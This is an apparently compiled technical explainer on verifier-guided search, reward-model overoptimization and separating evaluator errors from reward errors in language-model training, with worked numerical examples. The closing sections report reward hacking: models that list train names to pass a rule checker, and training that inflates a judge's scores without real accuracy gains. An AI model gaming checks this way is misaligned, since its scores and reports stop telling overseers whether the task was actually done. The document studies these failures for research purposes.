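Step-level beam search works like the beam search in speech recognizers, except that it adds one reasoning step at a time instead of one word, and a separate verifier scores the candidates. In one set-up from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search holds 4 partial solutions. The language model writes 12 possible next steps for each, the verifier scores all 48 candidates, and the search keeps the best 4. This repeats until the solutions are finished. A simpler alternative is repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently and discards none partway through.

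Two kinds of verifier are common. An outcome value model is trained on finished solutions, labelled by whether the final answer was right, and predicts the chance that a partial solution will end in a right answer. A process reward model scores individual steps, usually for correctness. If a solution opens with three lines of correct but pointless algebra, a good process reward model gives each line a high score, while a good outcome value model predicts a low chance of success. The difference is often smaller in practice, because some developers label each step by completing the solution from that point several times and counting how many completions reach the right answer.

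During the search, either kind of verifier is the evaluator V. The reward R is the answer check, which gives 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

Changing only the verifier is a swap test, like exchanging the value networks in Connect Four. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write the steps in every experiment, so the verifier accounts for the 4.9% by which the paper's new process reward model beat an outcome value model on both sets of mathematics problems. That comparison used the larger of two verifier sizes and 12 next steps per partial solution.

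### Finding the step where the search failed

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) traced individual failures to their cause in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. A journal version followed in 2026 as *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH.

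In their procedure, a tester goes through a failed search step by step. The model completes each partial solution several times, and a partial solution counts as usable if any completion reaches the right answer. The tester then checks whether the model generated any usable partial solutions at each step and, if so, whether the verifier kept one.

Suppose the model writes eight candidates for the third step, and only the second and seventh can lead to the right answer. If the verifier keeps four of the other six, the search can't reach the right answer from the candidates it kept, which is a selection failure. It is a generation failure if none of the eight can lead to the right answer.

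In searches guided by outcome value models, 77 to 89% of the failures came from selection. In these cases, the discarded candidate serves as the reference plan. R scores it higher than the candidates the search kept, but V does not, so these failures belong in the evaluator-error row of the four-outcome table.

The labels depend on how many completions the tester runs. If a partial solution leads to the right answer 10% of the time, ten completions will all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The tester would then label the partial solution unusable and might attribute a selection error to generation. The opposite mistake happens when a completion from a bad partial solution reaches the right answer by luck. The tester then attributes the error to the verifier, even though the verifier correctly discarded that partial solution.

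The verifier's errors mattered more as the search grew. On the hardest MATH problems, search guided by a process reward model scored 2.5 percentage points higher than repeated sampling at one sample, but 37.8 points lower at 32 samples.

Verifier errors can make guided search lose its lead over repeated sampling and fall behind. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and at each step the verifier has a 5% chance of discarding every usable candidate. Unless the search can backtrack, its chance of reaching the right answer is at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Repeated sampling has no such limit. A model that solves the problem 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts. Keeping more candidates would raise the limit on the search if it reduced the 5%, but the extra candidates may all descend from the same early step and share its mistake.

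### Two baselines for selection

The comparison with repeated sampling used coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage is also the success rate of a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one. The deficit of 37.8 points therefore comes entirely from the search, not from the choice of a final answer. A real system also has to make that choice, so its accuracy would be lower with either method, and the gap between the methods could be larger or smaller.

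The perfect selector gives a quick way to divide up failures when a system chooses among finished answers:

chance of success = chance that a correct candidate exists × chance of selecting one if it exists

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with enough samples, produced at least one correct answer for 98% of MATH problems (its coverage). Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, succeeded on only about 43% of them.

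Random choice is a lower baseline. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) studies agents that write proofs and may end a run with several candidates. For runs that contain a correct proof, it compares the agent's choice with a uniform random pick from the final candidates. If one of two final proofs is correct, a random pick succeeds half the time, so an agent that also succeeds half the time has gained nothing from its judgment. High coverage with little gain over random choice suggests that the evaluator is at fault. Low coverage suggests changing how the agent explores or solves the problem.

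As with the robot planners, low coverage alone does not establish a search error. The tester must also take a correct solution from another source and check how the verifier scores it.

### Tests on newer models

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, broke down the failures of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, much stronger models than those in the 2025 study. Each model wrote 16 answers per problem. Smaller models then chose one through a knockout tournament, comparing two answers at a time on aspects such as logic and domain knowledge.

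| Problems | Model | No correct candidate (% of problems) | Correct candidate not chosen (% of problems) | Selection's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.2 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 9% |
| HMMT (harder competition mathematics) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.4 | 6.5 | 16% |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 57.0 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3 | 13.7 | 29% |
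| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 12.7 | 15% |
| Chess (naming a legal square for a move) | GPT-5.2 | 19.0 | 8.7 | 31% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on less than 1% of the AIME and chess problems, and none of these failures were selection errors. In every row of the table, most failures occurred on problems where the model had produced no correct answer, which is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found.

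The two studies measured different things. The tournament judged finished answers, so a wrong decision eliminated only one of them. In a beam search, discarding a partial solution also removes everything that could have followed from it. Guan and Du note that most problems had several correct candidates, so the tournament could eliminate one and still succeed. Their results are good evidence about choosing among complete answers, but little evidence about whether a verifier can guide a current model step by step.

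When a correct answer was matched against an incorrect one, the vote favoured the correct one in 78 to 92% of matches, depending on the model and the type of problem. This suggests that the verifiers would often have recognized a correct answer if the model had written one. But these matches come from problems the model could sometimes solve, and answers to problems it could not solve may be harder to judge.

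*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* provides more direct evidence about step-by-step guidance, and it is less favourable. The paper trained a model to predict where a process reward model is unsure, so the search could explore more branches there. These predictions were good on new examples similar to the training data. In search, however, the method only matched ordinary beam search on models tuned to follow instructions. On reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, performance got worse as computation increased. The paper suggests that search leads to partial solutions unlike those in the training data, where both the scores and their uncertainty estimates are unreliable. A robot planner that searches for low predicted costs has the same problem.

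*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi) found no statistically significant benefit from guiding a tree search with a process reward model. The study tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 problems, too few to detect anything but a large benefit.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) describes a system that runs tests on several programs and chooses one of them. Sometimes the model has to write the tests itself. The paper divides selection failures into two kinds. In the first, the tests fail to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. This is a fault in what the evaluator measures, and better tests would help. In the second, the tests do distinguish them, but the rule that combines the results picks the wrong program, for example by giving unreliable tests too much weight. Fixing this requires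 a better rule.

When the models wrote the tests, performance on BigCodeBench was limited mainly by how poorly those tests distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, the models also failed to produce correct programs even after many attempts, so the same system needed different fixes on the two benchmarks.

### How many accepted answers are wrong

Many verifiers only accept or reject. Let p be the model's chance of writing a correct answer, t the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Among accepted answers, the share that are wrong is

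f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p))

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The model solves an easy task 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. All correct programs and 25% of wrong ones pass the unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
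|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 87% | 13% |
| Wrong and accepted | 13% × 25% = 3.25% | 87% × 25% = 21.75% |
| Accepted in total | 90.25% | 34.75% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 3.6% | 62.6% |

The tests are equally accurate on both tasks, but the programs they accept for the hard task are usually wrong because many more of the programs tested are wrong.

More samples raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer any more reliable. Iyengar gives the formula for a system that draws N answers and submits a random one of those accepted:

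chance of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a = tp is the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted. Drawing more samples cannot raise accuracy above a/s, which for the hard task is 0.13/0.3475, or 37.4%.

| Programs written for the hard task | At least one is correct | The submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
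| 3 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 75% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 37% |

When the model has written only a few programs, most failures occur because none of them is correct. By ten programs, it has usually written a correct one, and the main obstacle is wrong programs that pass the tests. A verifier that looks adequate with a few programs can therefore be the main cause of failure with more.

When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, programs accepted on later attempts are also more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues put 58% of the tasks in the easy group. Suppose the system submits the first program the verifier accepts and tries again only after a rejection. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. Most of the easy tasks are finished after that attempt, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third.

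In this example, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not. Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for every model, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

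Asking the verifier again may not help either, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Iyengar studied votes among eight language models acting as judges of mathematics answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Going from one vote to a majority of nine, each cast by a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones, as they did here when all the problems were pooled. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the votes reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right unless the tester knows that their errors are largely independent.

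A verifier can also do harm by rejecting correct answers, especially when there are few to choose from. Iyengar studied agents that repair software, with a language model scoring their repairs. When an agent made only one attempt, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other repair to use instead.

Comparisons between models need care because "false positive rate" can mean either the share of passing programs that are wrong or the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that more of the passing programs are wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass: 31% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Both can be true. If, hypothetically, the strong model solves 90% of tasks and the weak one 10%, the formula gives 3% wrong among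 the strong model's passing programs and 12% among the weak model's. A tester should therefore measure f again whenever the model changes.

### When the test is also the reward

Researchers have so far used a stricter check to find which accepted answers were wrong. For programs, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests to the original HumanEval tests. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but failed the hidden tests, which included decimals.

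Whether this is an evaluator error or a reward error depends on which tests the developers used in training.

| Training reward | Tests used at run time | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | Original tests | Evaluator error. R prefers a correct program, but V scores both programs the same. |
| Original tests | Original tests | Reward error. R and V both score the two programs the same. |
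| Original tests | All tests | Reward error. V prefers a correct program, so selection can hide the problem. |

In the second case V and R are the same test, so exposing the error requires an outside check, as with DeepSeekMath-V2's proof grader. For that check, a tester can run the hidden tests on the programs that passed the original tests. The tester can then look up which tests set the reward in training. The second case is easy to create by accident. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers often train reasoning models on answers that a verifier has accepted, so any wrong answers it accepted enter the training data.

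Hidden tests can't expose a verifier's errors if the verifier uses the same tests to choose a program. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varied the strength of the verifier on LiveCodeBench. The weakest verifier accepted every program, artificial ones rejected about 25, 50 or 75% of wrong programs, and the strongest ran all the public and private tests. This helps to separate generation from selection by showing how much a better verifier would improve results. But the full set of tests also decides which programs count as correct, so by definition the strongest verifier never accepts a wrong program, even if the tests have gaps.

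The stricter test can also have faults. In MBPP+, another set of programming tasks with extra tests, Stroebl and colleagues found 28 tasks where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. They excluded these tasks because the failures came mainly from a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. Other tasks don't specify what a program should do with unusual inputs such as an empty list, so some programs fail only because they handle those inputs differently from the way the test's author chose.

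In mathematics, checking only the final answer is a weak test because faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) found such solutions across models, sets of problems and search methods, and searching more or differently did not significantly reduce them. Yu and colleagues' procedure counts a partial solution as usable if it can reach the right answer, so discarding faulty reasoning may count as a selection error by the verifier. If the goal is a sound proof, the verifier was right and the error is in the answer check.

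Stroebl and colleagues also show that if a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, no amount of sampling with that verifier will let the weak model catch up. Whether this limit applies depends on which models are compared. Galanti and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts per task, chose among them with the original HumanEval tests and graded the choice on the extended tests. The model scored 89.4%, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 85.1% with a single attempt.

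### Predicting the effect of more samples

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* why extrapolating from results at a few small budgets can fail. They studied verifiers that score each answer, and two ways of using the scores: best-of-n selection, and rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above a threshold.

Raising the verifier's threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but rejects more correct ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold. Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy on a single problem, at any budget, depends only on this curve and the model's success rate p.

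Different parts of the curve matter at different budgets. With two samples, best-of-n has an accuracy of

p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC

where AUROC, the area under the curve, is again the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. With unlimited samples, only the strictest end of the curve matters. If m is how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores, accuracy approaches

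mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Two simple verifiers, both with an AUROC of 0.75, show the difference. Verifier A accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. Verifier B accepts 50% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The model solves the problem 30% of the time, and the system picks at random among the answers the verifier accepts, or among all answers if the verifier accepts none.

| Samples | Accuracy with verifier A | Accuracy with verifier B |
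|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 56% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 56% | 100% |

The results for one or two samples don't distinguish A from B. Dorner and colleagues proved a more general version for best-of-n. If accuracy under one verifier levels off below 100%, accuracy under another can stay as close to it as you like up to any chosen number of samples, then fall to 0% or rise to 100%. They saw a milder version on GSM8K, where verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy at small sampling budgets but different accuracy at larger ones.

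On a single problem, accuracy can fall as samples are added only if, somewhere on the verifier's scale, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones. Reward-model overoptimization involves the same kind of fall. Even if higher scores always mean a better chance of being correct, early results cannot show whether accuracy will stop improving or eventually reach 100%.

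The proof rules out predicting from the accuracy curve alone, but a tester can also measure the verifier's errors directly. Iyengar measured them on small labelled samples and put the error rates into the success formula. With a simulated verifier that sometimes accepted wrong answers, forecasts from 32 samples per task were off by an average of 1.9 points at budgets of up to 8,192 samples. Extending the early success curve with a power law gave an error of 7.6 points, because the power law kept rising after the real curve had flattened.

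The advantage of Iyengar's method over the power law was smaller with real unit tests. On a set of competition programming problems, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the power law. It did worse than the power law for software-repair agents that submit their highest-scoring attempt, with an error of 3.3 points compared with 1.6. Predicting the results of choosing the top-scoring attempt requires knowing how often the very highest scores go to wrong answers, and a small sample contains few such scores.

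## Checking whether the reward itself is wrong

The tests for evaluator errors use the training reward R as their yardstick, so they can't show that R is wrong. For that, a tester has to compare R with the intended goal U. There are three checks, listed here in the order a tester should try them:

1. Score outcomes of known quality and see whether R ranks them correctly.
2. Optimize against R while an independent judge scores the results.
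3. Solve a small version of the task exactly, so that neither the evaluator nor the search can be at fault.

### Ranking outcomes of known quality

The ranking check needs no training. The tester describes two outcomes, one clearly better than the other, and works out the reward for each. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this check to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. It compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but 7 of the 9 reward functions scored the crash higher.

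Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision. A car that crashes after 500 metres scores 500 − 100 = 400, while a car that stays parked scores 0. The penalty would have to exceed 500 for parking to score higher than this crash, and longer trips would need a larger penalty.

A learned reward model has no formula to inspect, so the tester needs many examples. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. The best reward model in the paper's main results averaged 84.1% over six categories, but it scored 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

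They then tested how well these scores predict a reward model's usefulness. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The researchers also trained language models against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Training against some of the top scorers produced worse language models, because those reward models were built from a different base model than the one being trained.

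A reward model that fails the ranking check is a poor choice for training. One that passes may still be unsafe to use, because the check uses a fixed set of answers and training changes the answers that the reward model has to score.

### Optimizing against the reward

The optimization check lets the answers change. It applies the three-curve test using training, or selection from more samples, instead of a larger search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the version that most later work follows.

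Ideally, people would judge the answers at every stage, but this costs too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model defines what is good in this experiment, so any disagreement is an error in the proxy.

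They optimized in two ways: best-of-n selection by the proxy's score, and reinforcement learning with PPO. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the new system's answers have moved from the original system's:

KL = average of ln(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

The average is over the new system's answers, and the unit is the nat. If the two systems behave identically, the divergence is 0. An answer that the new system gives 55 times as often as the original contributes about 4 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of samples:

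KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats this figure as an upper bound. That is the safer reading when a model often repeats the same answer, because selection then has less to change.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

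The gold score is set to 0 for the original system. Roughly, α measures how much optimization raises the gold score, and β measures how much the proxy's mistakes reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
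|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at about 147 samples and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Most of the gain comes from the first 10 samples, and the decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. In general, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it can't be right close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

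Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

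Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a fair way to compare amounts of optimization only within one method. Adding a KL penalty, as developers often do to limit overoptimization, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Evenly spread noise in the proxy could not have made the gold score fall, for the same reason it can't make R fall in best-of-n search. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

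### One mistake in two roles

The proxy in this experiment had the same faults under both methods, but they count as different kinds of error. In the PPO runs, training changed the language model's weights to increase the proxy's score, so the proxy was the reward R and its mistakes were reward errors. In the best-of-n runs, the proxy only chose among finished answers, so it was an evaluator V, the gold score took the place of R, and the proxy's mistakes were evaluator errors.

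Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to a confident wrong answer and 0.7 to a plain correct one.

| Use of the reward model | R (wrong, correct) | V (wrong, correct) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the language model | 0.9, 0.7 | none | Reward error |
| Selects answers from a model trained with an answer key | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.7 | Evaluator error |
| Trains the model and selects its answers | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | Reward error |

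Removing the reward model ends its influence at once if the developers used it only to select answers. But if they used it to train the language model, the language model's weights still make confident wrong answers more likely.

Selection can also only pick from answers the language model already writes. If 1% of its answers are confident but wrong, a batch of 16 contains at least one about 15% of the time. Training can make such answers the majority of what the model writes.

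Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested language-model judges in both roles. In the training experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model answered school word problems from GSM8K without showing its reasoning. It then judged its own answers without an answer key, and training favoured the ones it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%.

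To confirm that the judge was responsible, Zhou ran a swap test on the reward, keeping the algorithm and data but rewarding answers that matched the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

In the selection experiment, a smaller model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems. Nobody trained it on the judge's scores, so the judge's mistakes were evaluator errors. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

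A score can also shape a system through its prompt. Wahi describes a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system did not become more precise at identifying defects, which was its real task. The weights stayed the same, but the new prompt applied to every later task, so the judge's score is better classified as a reward.

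### Mistakes of the critic

PPO adds a third score, the critic's estimate of future reward. Training uses it to decide how much credit or blame each word deserves. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, a common choice of settings gives

credit for a word = R − critic's estimate just before that word

Suppose a solution has a 99% chance of success until it makes a false claim, after which it has none. The final answer is wrong, so the reward R is 0. Each word's credit is R minus the estimated chance of success just before that word. With exact estimates, the false claim and the sound steps before it each get 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, and every later word gets 0. But 99% of the solutions that begin with those sound steps succeed, and in those solutions the steps get 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Over many solutions, the steps' credit averages zero, while the claim's credit averages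 −0.99. A critic that estimates 50% throughout gives every word of the failed solution −0.5, so training discourages the words after the claim as much as the claim itself.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case like this. One answer followed a correct step with the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. Repeated completions from before and after the claim showed that the chance of success had fallen by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose by 4. Over many such comparisons, the critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is close to chance.

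Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, give part of the explanation. Every position in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. If vₜ is the critic's estimate at position t and v̄ is the average of its estimates over the answer, the critic's squared error splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation in the estimates, including variation that matches the true chance of success. The critic had a similar fault in mazes where the researchers knew the true values. As the mazes grew, its estimates became smoother and less accurate.

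None of this means the reward is wrong. Wang and colleagues kept the same reward and changed only the critic's design and training loss. This raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models, so the original critic had been limiting the models' scores. The new critic was still poor at predicting the direction of change, with 52.7% correct in a controlled comparison.

A bad critic usually limits how much R rises, whereas a bad reward lets R rise without improving U. If R on the finished answers has gone up and U has gone down, the reward is wrong, even if the critic is also bad. The finished model normally runs without its critic, but if the developers keep the critic to guide a search, it becomes an evaluator and its mistakes count as evaluator errors.

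### Solving a small version exactly

When a trained system behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the system may have learned poorly from a correct reward. If the task has few enough states, the tester can separate these cases with value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. Choosing the best action by these values earns the most reward possible, so if the resulting behaviour is still bad, the reward must be wrong.

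*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) gives an example from a teaching tool in which an agent moves around a grid that contains pits. When the designers set the reward for falling into a pit to +5, the trained agent headed for one, and they at first blamed the reward. But value iteration showed that a pit is the best destination only if its reward is above 7.774, so the agent had failed to learn the better route. With a reward of +20, the behaviour looked the same, but this time the exact solution also led to the nearest pit, and the trained agent matched it in all 10 runs.

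An exact solution can also serve as the end point of a curve that tracks true reward as a proxy reward is optimized. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced such curves in small decision problems, from random behaviour to the best possible policy for the proxy. For some proxies, the true reward first rose and then fell. The end point has no evaluator or search error, so the bad result there must come from the proxy.

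The paper's explanation is geometric. To illustrate it, suppose a cleaning robot has 3 hours and can spend x hours cleaning thoroughly and y hours cleaning quickly, which spreads dirt around. The true benefit is U = 3x − y, but the reward is R = x + 2y. Training changes x and y in the direction that raises R fastest, so it adds two hours of quick cleaning for each hour of thorough cleaning until the time runs out.

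| Stage | Thorough | Quick | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 | 1 |
| Best possible by R | 0 hours | 3 hours | 6 | −3 |

While there is time to spare, adding both kinds of cleaning raises both R and U. Once the spare time is used up, the only way to raise R is to replace thorough cleaning with quick cleaning, which lowers U. A tester who stopped increasing R when the spare time ran out would think the reward was adequate.

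Exact planning is usually impossible for language models, but a small task can at least have exact correctness labels. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a rule table, but the reward depends only on the last pair. Each output digit is 1 or 2, so there are 4,096 possible answers, of which 1,024 earn full reward and one is correct. The training method compares answers to the same prompt and doesn't update the model if they all earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model from a partly wrong answer towards the correct one.

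A small version helps only if it keeps the feature that the reward gets wrong. If the tester shrank the cup-carrying task to a grid in which cups never break, the reward that ignores breakage would pass.

### Recent measurements

Reward hacking means finding ways to score highly without doing the task as intended. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documentation for recent frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, still reports it. A study has to rule out evaluator errors and failures of learning before it can attribute such behaviour to the reward.

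Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated the optimization check with current models in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions using criteria written by physicians.

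Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions the decline was steeper, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

An evaluator error is an unlikely explanation. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, which has no critic and compares the rewards of different answers to the same prompt. When the model answered, no outside evaluator chose among candidates. Even if the model compared possible answers internally, it had learned to predict the training judge well, since its reward on the training domain averaged 98% late in training. The error is therefore in the reward, provided that the stronger judge's score reflects real quality.

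The gold score can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model for legal reasoning, and the model's accuracy was already falling early in training.

| Training step | Reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, so a small average change in the answers was enough to do damage. By the end of training, the model had lost 141 correct answers and gained 4 on a larger set of 320 examples. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The training method again had no critic, and the reward went up, so the evidence points to the reward as the source of the error. Accuracy on questions with known answers is also a better measure here than another judge's opinion.

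A faulty reward can also do little measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One earned its reward by passing the original unit tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests clearly fail the ranking check: of the 2,821 rewarded programs that passed them but failed the extra tests, Zhang judged 48% to be genuinely wrong. (Many of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests.)

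After 400 training steps, the two models differed by 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. Wrong programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model had already made the same kinds of errors. Zhang concluded that training had probably selected existing mistakes rather than taught the model to exploit the tests. The result covers short training runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that weak tests are safe for larger models.

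Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, on which tasks the reward would most often be wrong. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to be the ones where training later rewarded more wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

How much overoptimization is possible also depends on how often the model is wrong. In Zhou's experiments, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. After training, it overstated accuracy by 9 percentage points when the model could reason in full and was right about 84% of the time, and by 74 points when the model had to answer without reasoning.

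### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documented language models exploiting a checking program. Each task describes several trains and identifies the eastbound ones. The model has to write a general logical rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The program accepts any rule that labels every train in the task correctly.

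Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of writing a rule. The program accepted these lists because they label every train in the task correctly. In other cases, a model wrote something that looked like a rule but depended on the names of individual cars.

To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5 mini gave no answers that were lists of names at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 40 of these answers occurred in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models gave none.

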